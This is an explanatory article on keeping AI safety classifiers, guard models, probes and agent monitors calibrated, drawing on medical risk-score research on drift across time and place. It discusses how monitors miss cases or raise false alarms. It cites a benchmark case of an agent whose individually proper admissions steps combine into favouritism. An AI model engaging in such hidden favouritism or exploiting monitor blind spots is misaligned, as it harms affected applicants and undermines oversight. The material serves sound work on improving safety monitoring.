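# Keeping AI safety classifiers and risk scores calibrated as conditions change

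## What does it mean for a safety classifier to be calibrated?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request, output or action for harm, so that an AI system can block it, refuse it, flag it or pass it to a person. Companies place these classifiers around their language models because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough by itself. Developers test each classifier on one set of data, but a score of 0.8 may no longer mean what it meant in the test after the users, the policies or the guarded model change. Medicine has worked on the same problem for decades in the scores doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and it is the source of most of the vocabulary.

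### From a score to an action

Safety classifiers differ in what they read. A guard model is a separate language model that reads the conversation. The one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels the user's prompt for safety, then classifies each token of the reply (a word or a piece of one) as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as the reply is generated. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards, which are the numbers that model computes while producing an answer. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe needs very little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind used the findings when it put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini.

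A refusal classifier determines whether a model's answer reaches the user. In *SentGuard* (2026), the classifier scores the reply sentence by sentence, and the user sees only the sentences that pass. Other monitors check an agent's actions step by step instead of checking messages. In one case from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test set for such monitors, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with faculty. Each step looks proper, but together they set up favouritism towards candidates with ties to particular professors. Some scores apply to a person. American courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. AI providers do something similar when they act on accounts. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models lists intervening with accounts that submit flagged content as one use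 of the scores.

A system needs a rule for acting on a classifier's score. The simplest rule, used in *SentGuard*, is to block or revise text when the probability of "unsafe" reaches a threshold. Working systems often use more complex rules. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that handle images and text, has separate thresholds for each category of harm, and for queries and responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) outputs, at every token, the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It flags the response when one token's score passes a high threshold or two consecutive scores pass a lower one. This is because a single threshold is triggered by isolated spikes, and a rule that requires a long run of high scores cannot catch a short harmful answer.

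### Ranking well and being right

A safety classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the requests it scores 0.3, about 30% should be harmful. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the c-statistic in medicine. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

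A classifier can have the first without the second. Here are three invented classifiers and six requests, two of them harmful:

| Request | Harmful? | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.095 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.090 |
| 3 | no | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| 4 | no | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| 5 | no | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 6 | no | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.002 |
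| Sum of scores | 2 harmful | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| Flagged at 0.5 | | 2 | 6 | 0 |

All three rank the requests perfectly, so all three have an AUROC of 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, A flags exactly the harmful requests, B flags everything and C flags nothing.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

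### The measures

The simplest measure of calibration is the O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number the model predicted (the sum of its probabilities). A value below 1 means the model overestimates risk. Classifier A scores 1, B scores 0.4 and C scores 10. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the O:E ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignancies than the model predicted.

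The calibration intercept and slope come from a regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the prediction. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and the regression is

log-odds of harm = a + b × log-odds of p.

The calibration slope is b when the regression estimates both a and b. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, for example, requests that score 0.99 are harmful about 91% of the time, and those that score 0.01 are harmful about 9% of the time. The calibration intercept is a when the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. It is below 0 if the predictions are too high overall and above 0 if they are too low. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right, but its intercept of 0.81 means that they were too low overall. Correcting for that intercept multiplies the odds by about 2.25, which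 turns a predicted 10% into about 20%. ADNEX's AUROC of 0.91 does not measure this error.

A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted probability, either for groups of similar scores or as a smoothed line. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues regard the curve, with confidence intervals, as the key tool, since a model can overestimate in one range and underestimate in another while a single summary number looks fine. The curve needs a lot of data, though. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to label about two million randomly sampled requests to find 200 harmful ones.

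Machine learning papers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the analyst sorts cases into groups by score, measures the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The result depends on how the analyst chooses the groups.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), so it reflects both discrimination and calibration. Lower is better. In the table, A scores 0.003, B 0.39 and C 0.27. A useless classifier that gave every request the same probability of one third would score 0.22, which is better than B and C, even though both rank the requests perfectly.

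Accuracy and F1 (which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct) are common in papers on guard models, but they cannot replace these measures. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the Brier score improved but accuracy and F1 got clearly worse. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures they reviewed that failed both of their tests. Correct probabilities do not maximise it, and it neither measures purely statistical performance nor properly accounts for the consequences of errors.

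### Four levels of calibration

Statisticians arrange calibration in a hierarchy, each level stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration: the average prediction equals the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful. The O:E ratio is 1.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the predictions are neither too extreme nor too timid on average. The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.
- Moderate calibration: among cases with a predicted probability of x, a share x is harmful, for every x. The calibration curve lies on the diagonal.
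- Strong calibration: the same holds for every combination of inputs that the model uses.

Moderate calibration is the realistic goal in practice, since strong calibration requires a fully correct model. It is also the level needed for applying a threshold to a probability. The lower levels are still useful as quick checks. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) points out that mean calibration is necessary for moderate calibration, so a bad O:E ratio is enough to rule out moderate calibration. But a moderately calibrated guard model can still be miscalibrated for particular groups. Among all requests that score 0.3, it could be right on average while its scores are far too high for one language and too low for another. Only separate calibration curves for each group would reveal this.

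*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study in which the true risks are known, sets numerical limits on the error allowed at each level of calibration. Mean calibration allows an average error of at most 0.01. Weak calibration also requires an intercept within 0.1 of zero and a slope within 0.1 of one, and moderate calibration further requires an average gap of at most 0.015 along the smoothed calibration curve. For outcomes with a 3% event rate, the study tightens the 0.01 and 0.015 limits to 0.003 and 0.0045, because absolute limits are easy to meet when events are rare. Harmful cases in AI safety can be far rarer than 3%.

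### When harm is rare

Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The classifier misses 10% of the harmful requests (its false negative rate) and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate), so it catches 90 harmful requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 90 out of about 1,090, or about 8%.

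If the harmful requests now fall to 20 in a million, the classifier catches 18 and still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so the PPV drops to about 2%. The classifier and both of its error rates are unchanged, but it is no longer calibrated. If it gives every flagged request a probability of about 8%, which was correct before, it now predicts about 84 harmful requests among those it flags. Only 18 are harmful, which gives an O:E ratio of 0.21.

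The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

odds that a flag is correct = (odds of harm before the flag) × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which is 900 in this example. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which deals with scores for violent reoffending, calculates that at a base rate of 1% a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be correct. At a base rate of 100 in a million it needs 9,999, so a classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests would need a false positive rate no higher than about 0.009%. The same paper estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where the base rate was 17.3%, which gives a PPV of about 47%.

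The effect is large even when harm is fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* assumes that 8% of queries in real use are malicious. At that base rate, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of benign ones has a PPV of 44%. *PreAct-Bench* also scored seven language models as monitors at the same base rate, and none reached a PPV of 70% while missing at most 25% of the unethical cases.

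False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because a monitor may check an agent many times during one task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks give a harmless task a 40% chance of at least one alarm. Twenty checks give it a 64% chance. A false positive rate therefore means little unless we know whether it is per message, per action or per task.

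Rarity also makes bad calibration hard to see in averages. Suppose the classifier in the example gives each of its 1,090 flagged requests a probability of 0.9, when the true share is 0.08, and is almost exactly right about the rest. The flagged group is about a thousandth of the traffic, so it adds only 0.0009 to the ECE, even though the probabilities the system acts on are wrong by a factor of eleven. A classifier that gave every request the base rate, 0.0001, would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For rare harms, an ECE over all traffic is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, and the useful measure is calibration among cases near or above the threshold.

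### Where to put the threshold

Decision theory gives a direct answer. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless request and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through, and count correct decisions as free. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Not acting costs p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, that is, when

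p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Surgeons who use ADNEX often choose a 10% threshold, accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (19 to one) to 40% (three to two), so even for a well-studied decision, weighing needless operations against missed necessary ones is a matter of judgement.

If missing a harmful request does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. In the earlier example of a million requests, if 100 are harmful, acting on every flag prevents 90 × 50 = 4,500 units of harm and causes about 1,000 through false alarms. If only 20 are harmful, it prevents 900 units and still causes about 1,000, so it does more harm than good. The formula also gives different thresholds for different actions, because wrongly suspending an account does much more harm than wrongly sending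 a conversation to a reviewer. The same calibrated probability can be compared with both thresholds.

Developers often set thresholds without treating the score as a probability. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary traffic and 5 on the false negative rate. Because the weights apply to rates and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, they imply that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, even though the weight on false positives is ten times larger. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a missed attack is implied to be about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and if one in 50,000 is, about 5,000 times as bad. The weights therefore depend on an assumed base rate, which can go out of date without anyone noticing.

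### Does a fixed threshold need calibration?

One could argue that a score of 0.7 doesn't need to mean a 70% probability, because the system only checks whether the score has passed the threshold.

Calibration matters if the threshold came from the cost formula, because that formula applies to true probabilities. In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. The scores ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, and at the usual threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice the 110 selected by QRISK2.

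If the threshold is based on a target error rate, the scores do not need to be probabilities. An operator can set the threshold at the score that 1% of a sample of harmless prompts exceed. This works as long as the scores keep their scale. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that in one case, replacing the guarded model raised the false positive rate at such a threshold from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. Even without an update, a good ranking does not guarantee good detection at a strict threshold. In Gao's results, one probe on an agent had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

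Developers who build on someone else's classifier depend on the scale in the same way. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the new scores represent the probability of a policy violation more accurately and would stay more consistent across future models. OpenAI still warns in its current guide that custom policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one performance figure for each category of harm, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. That figure depends only on the ranking and the base rate, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation.

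Ranking is enough for some uses. If a team can read 500 conversations a day and always picks those with the highest scores, any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves the selection the same. Ranking is also enough for comparing two candidate classifiers on the same data, as long as someone sets a new threshold for the one chosen. But the team can't tell from the order alone whether the 500th conversation was worth reading, or how much harm is in the conversations ranked below it. And if the team merges the queues of two classifiers, such as one for cyberattacks and one for self-harm, a score of 0.6 has to mean the same thing in both.

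## What have medical risk scores shown about validity across time and place?

When developers report an AUROC or an O:E ratio for a risk score, they describe its performance on one set of patients. Medical researchers have often retested unchanged scores years later or in other hospitals, and their results show which properties of a score tend to last.

### Internal, temporal and geographic validation

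Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population that its developers used to build it. The simplest method is to hold back a random part of the data for testing. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the data, refit the model to each, and measure how much better each refitted model does on its own sample than on the original data. These methods can detect overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data, but they can't show whether the model works at other hospitals or in other years, because the test patients come from the same hospitals and years as the training patients.

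External validation tests a model on new patients. *Validation of prediction models* (Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2017) defines temporal validation as a test on later patients at the centres where the developers built the model, and geographic validation as a test at other centres. By these definitions, testing a guard model on a held-back part of its own dataset, however large, is internal validation. Testing it on next year's traffic would be temporal validation, and testing it in another product or country would be geographic validation.

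### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that researchers should never call a model "externally valid". An external test shows how the model performed on one sample of patients in one place and period. The model may perform differently in other places or periods, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time.

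Patients vary between hospitals even when the hospitals use the same inclusion criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, the average age of patients at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. A model that is right on average at the specialist centres will overestimate risk at the others, unless its inputs account for the whole difference in malignancy rates.

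Measurements vary with the people and equipment that take them. When 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share each clinician recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%. A later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Judgments about outcomes vary too. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52. A model can even get worse when measurements improve, because its developers fitted its weights to the cruder ones.

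Medical risk scores perform differently in different periods because treatments, patients and record-keeping change. Doctors who act on a score also prevent some of the events it predicts, which makes its later predictions look wrong. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that every model eventually goes out of date, though usually nobody states when.

No finite number of tests can prove that a model will work in the next hospital. One could therefore object that "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" sets an impossible standard, and that its claim is true of every model and tells us little. The paper does accept that good performance in tens of varied locations, on recent data and with little variation between them, would be important and reassuring, though still no guarantee. I think the useful part of its argument is that researchers should report where and when they tested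 a model and how much its performance varied, instead of calling it "validated". The paper also criticises two common shortcuts. Some researchers call a model validated once its AUROC passes 0.7 or 0.8, a threshold that has no scientific basis and ignores calibration. Some journals require one external validation with every new model, which may encourage researchers to pick a setting where the result is good.

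### Changes over time

EuroSCORE estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers built it on data from 128 centres in eight European countries, and it had an AUROC of 0.79, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. Researchers later compared its predictions with what happened in 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Van Calster and colleagues give the results:

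| | Average predicted mortality | Observed mortality | O:E ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, while the score went from overestimating deaths by about a third to predicting 2.7 times as many as occurred. Anyone who monitored only how well the score ranked patients would have missed this change.

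Predicted and observed mortality moved in opposite directions. Patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, so EuroSCORE predicted higher mortality. At the same time, anaesthesia and care after surgery improved, so a patient with a given score became less likely to die. Better care may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a complete national series over 15 years, shows the same pattern in a single age group. In-hospital mortality among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4% in the last year, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high.

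An error of this size can distort assessments of hospitals as well as individual decisions. If a hospital's patients had died at twice the national rate for their level of risk at the end of the period, its O:E ratio would have been about 0.74, and it would have appeared to do better than expected. Developers replaced the score with EuroSCORE II in 2012. It ranks patients about as well as the original (0.81 against 0.79), and the main improvement was in calibration. They have since developed EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate the predictions for current patients.

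EuroSCORE is a single model, so its history can't show whether a different kind of model would have stayed calibrated longer. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) compared seven models that predict whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury in hospital. Some were regressions, and others were machine learning models such as a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network. The researchers built all seven using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them on each of the next nine years of admissions.

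Discrimination held for all seven models, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but calibration got worse, and every model drifted towards overestimating risk. The incidence of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%. If the average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, that fall alone would have brought the O:E ratio down to 0.81. The regressions' overestimates grew over the years, while those of the random forest and the neural network stayed small and stable. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimates mainly to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between models to changes in how strongly each predictor was associated with the outcome.

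This is some evidence that flexible models are more robust, but the advantage is not specific to machine learning. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, also modelled death within 30 days of admission. In it, a type of regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting drifted about as little as the random forest. Both models were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. A likely explanation is that a regression with slightly the wrong shape can still be right on average for the original patients, but its errors no longer cancel out when the mix changes. No choice of model helps when the base rate changes for reasons that the inputs don't capture, such as better care.

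More recent work suggests that drift is uneven across models and years. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three surgical risk models from 2014 to 2023 under a monitoring system that recalibrated a model when its calibration slipped. Accuracy and calibration got worse in all three. The system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The pneumonia and readmission models each needed two recalibrations in 2020, but in several other years neither needed any.

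### Changes from place to place

The Wang model predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 will die in hospital. Researchers tested it on data from 24 cohorts in 16 countries, and Van Calster and colleagues report pooled results and 95% prediction intervals. A prediction interval gives the range of results to expect in one new place, whereas a confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average over all places. A hospital deciding whether to use the model therefore needs the prediction interval.

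| Measure | Pooled result | 95% prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

If the model predicts 100 deaths at a new hospital, the hospital should expect between 23 and 189. The model overestimates risk on average, but it may well underestimate risk at a new hospital. The calibration slope is more predictable. Its whole interval lies below 1, so the predictions will almost certainly be too extreme wherever someone uses the model. A developer could therefore correct this shared part of the error once, but correcting the rest requires local data. The interval for the AUROC is also wide, and the model ranks patients well in some places but only slightly better than chance in others.

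A single test could therefore mislead. A team that happened to test the Wang model at a hospital with an O:E ratio of 1 could have reported excellent average calibration, while a test at another hospital could have found half as many deaths as the model predicted.

The variation is smaller within one country, but it still exists. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, rebuilt a model of five-year survival from the records of 55,593 English patients diagnosed with this lung disease between 2004 and September 2012. They tested it on 10,907 patients diagnosed between then and the end of 2014. The model predicted that 76% would survive, and 79% did. A version fitted without London patients predicted 75% survival for the later London patients, and 81% survived. A version fitted without North East patients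 was wrong by only 0.04 percentage points for the later patients there. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 in all three tests.

The North East result is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 235 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the calibration intercept runs from −0.25 to 0.34, which includes the 0.28 that Elayan and colleagues measured in the national test. The model could be as badly calibrated in the North East as it is nationally, and a sample this small would not reliably show it. Their study also illustrates a problem with any score that predicts events years ahead. To learn who survives for five years, developers need patients diagnosed at least five years ago, so the model is already behind current practice when they publish it.

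A model can rank patients very well in a new place and still be severely miscalibrated. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) reports on a random forest that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioiodine treatment. At a hospital not included in the development data, the model's AUROC was close to 0.90, but its O:E ratio was 0.613 and its calibration slope was 0.304. With a slope that low and an intercept of zero, a prediction of 99% corresponds to a true risk of about 80%, and a prediction of 1% to about 20%. So the relative robustness of random forests in the Veterans Affairs data did not carry over to this model.

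### Why ranking usually travels better than calibration

The structure of a typical risk model explains much of this pattern. A logistic regression calculates

log-odds of the event = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … ,

where the x values describe the patient, each b is the effect of one predictor, and a is the baseline, which is the log-odds for a reference patient whose x values are all zero. If a new hospital has a different baseline but the same effects, everyone's true log-odds shift by the same amount. The model still puts patients in the right order, so its AUROC hardly changes. But all of its probabilities are now too high, or all are too low.

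Austin and colleagues tested whether real hospitals differ in this way. They studied 14,857 patients with heart failure at 90 hospitals in Ontario, in two periods about five years apart, using a model with 11 predictors of death within a year. The baseline risk, meaning the risk of death for the same reference patient, was between about 17% and 29% at 95% of the hospitals. A single model for the whole province would have predicted about 22% at every hospital. After adjustment for the predictors, the odds of death were 11% lower in the second period.

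Most of the change was in the baseline, and the effects of the predictors were much more stable. Between the two periods, only one of the 11 effects changed by a statistically significant amount, and chance alone could easily produce one such result in 11 tests. Between hospitals, the effect of one of the nine predictors that could be tested varied significantly. The authors warn that such tests may miss real differences even with this much data. The overall strength of the predictors also varied somewhat between hospitals, with a calibration slope between 0.76 and 1.26 at 95% of them.

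A baseline shifts whenever something outside the model, such as better surgery or a new virus, makes the event more or less common. The ranking gets worse only if the relations between the inputs and the outcome also change, which happens less often. Van Calster and colleagues likewise conclude from the wider literature that calibration is usually more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of time and place. In a similar case in AI, one of Shire and Kim's probes raised far more false alarms after an update, although its ranking barely changed.

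The AUROC depends not only on the model but also on how much the patients differ from one another. If they are all at similar risk, their scores bunch together and they are harder for any model to rank. For the same reason, a guard model will have a higher AUROC when tested on blatant attacks and small talk than when tested on borderline requests.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. It is the closest medical parallel to a commercial safety classifier, because one company built it and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, each of which had to choose a threshold for alerts.

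Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites, but outside researchers found much worse results. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). In the first of these studies, at the University of Michigan in 2021, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Another of the studies covered nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

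Here the ranking itself had failed, and one reason was probably the choice of inputs. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model's score partly repeated the doctor's own judgement. To exclude that help, the third study, by Kamran and colleagues at Michigan in 2024, also measured performance using only the predictions made before treatment began. The AUROC fell from 0.62 overall to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

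The two Michigan studies also show that the same threshold can give different PPVs. Both studies used a threshold of 6 and found almost identical AUROCs, but the PPV was 12% in the first and 8% in the second. Sepsis was less common in the second study (4.9% of patients, against 6.6% in the first). Applying the first study's error rates to the second study's base rate gives a PPV of about 9%, so the lower base rate can account for most of the difference.

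Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a different kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, using the scores it produced in live use. All four systems had tuned it first. To compare them, the authors found the score in each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

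| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | False positive rate | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1 on the same patients, in every system and at every threshold. Version 1 had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.84. But tuning did not make scores comparable across the four systems. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would raise more false alarms if it copied Michigan's threshold of 14.

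The scores are not probabilities either. If a score of 37 meant a 37% chance of sepsis, at least 37% of the patients flagged at Emory should have developed it, but only 25% did. At MetroHealth, at least 35% should have developed it, and 20% did. In Michigan the two figures were almost equal, at 14% and 13%. A doctor who moved from Michigan to MetroHealth and kept reading the scores the same way would greatly overestimate the risk.

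MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, and an alert there multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15, compared with about 5 in Oregon. But a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the variation. The model seems better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that begins in hospital, and the two academic centres, Michigan and Oregon, had more complex patients. Laboratory routines also differed. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% in Michigan. If we count the excluded cases as missed, Michigan's threshold caught about 42% of its sepsis cases, not 60%.

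The study didn't include an untuned version 2, so it doesn't show how much the local tuning helped. The improvement over version 1 could come from the tuning, the new type of model or better inputs.

### When the definition of the outcome changes

Dutta and colleagues held the model and the patients fixed and changed only the definition of sepsis. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 of its own past visits. It then ran the model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals between March and August 2024, without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta and colleagues compared the scores with three standard definitions. Sepsis-3 is common in research, and the hospitals had used it to train the model. American hospitals use SEP-1 for quality reporting. The Adult Sepsis Event is a definition for public health surveillance and requires sustained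 antibiotic treatment.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The definition of sepsis also affects how many alerts count as correct. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of visits, and 11.4% of those met Sepsis-3. Only 1.2% of all visits met SEP-1, so even if the model had flagged every one of them, no more than about 6% of its alerts would have been correct under that definition. The model ranked visits best under SEP-1, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the PPV over all thresholds, was not the largest under that definition, because fewer than half as many visits met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3. Differences in definition also make the results for version 1 harder to compare. A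 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, while the Michigan team used a definition based on SEP-1 and found 0.63. Some of that gap may come from the definitions rather than the hospitals. A guard model's measured performance similarly depends on whose policy is used to define harmful requests.

The model's expected calibration error was 0.05 for Sepsis-3, the lowest of the three. Only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the base rate. The paper itself describes the calibration as relatively poor. It also reports no drift during the study, but the study lasted less than six months and checked for drift using weekly AUROCs and precision-recall curves, which can miss the kind of change that affected EuroSCORE.

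### Where ranking fails

A model ranks patients poorly in new places when it relies on signals that go with the outcome only where it was trained. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 in internal validation, on a random part of the developers' own data. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched the patients on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order. Almost all of the network's apparent skill came from patient characteristics and how the hospital had handled the patients. The scanner is a useful clue only while a hospital keeps sending its likely fractures to the same machine, so the network would be close to useless at a hospital that works differently.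 Antibiotic orders were a similar signal in Epic's first sepsis model.

Large reviews have found that risk scores often rank patients less accurately in new data. An external validation of 104 models for cardiovascular disease found a median AUROC of 0.64, down from 0.76 in the developers' data. Adjusting for the greater similarity among the new patients raised the median to 0.68, so that similarity explained about a third of the loss. The rest presumably came from the models and from differences in measurement.

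Patel and colleagues found similar drops in performance among Epic's other products. An index of the risk of death within a year or less had a pooled AUROC of 0.76, against 0.89 in Epic's own tests, and a model that predicts missed appointments fell from 0.77 to about 0.6. The death-risk index's error rates also differed widely between groups at the same threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer, it flagged 63% of those who died and 30% of those who survived. Among people aged 65 or older in the community, it flagged 23% and 2%. Patel and colleagues could not pool any results on calibration because most of the studies had not reported it. The published evidence on Epic's scores, the most widely used commercial family in the review, is therefore mainly about how well they rank patients by risk, which tends to hold up in new settings but often got worse in these studies.

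Recalibration can't fix a risk score that no longer ranks patients accurately by risk, because it doesn't change their order. A hospital using such a score needs a model with different inputs or weights.

### When performance holds

Some models keep working at new sites and in later periods. Epic's index of patient deterioration had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites, although individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* tested a model at 19 hospitals as new variants of the COVID-19 virus arrived. Its AUROC was 0.78 in both the original patients and the Delta wave, even though the Delta patients were younger and had fewer other illnesses. The rate of kidney injury was also nearly unchanged, going from 13.7% to 13.8%.

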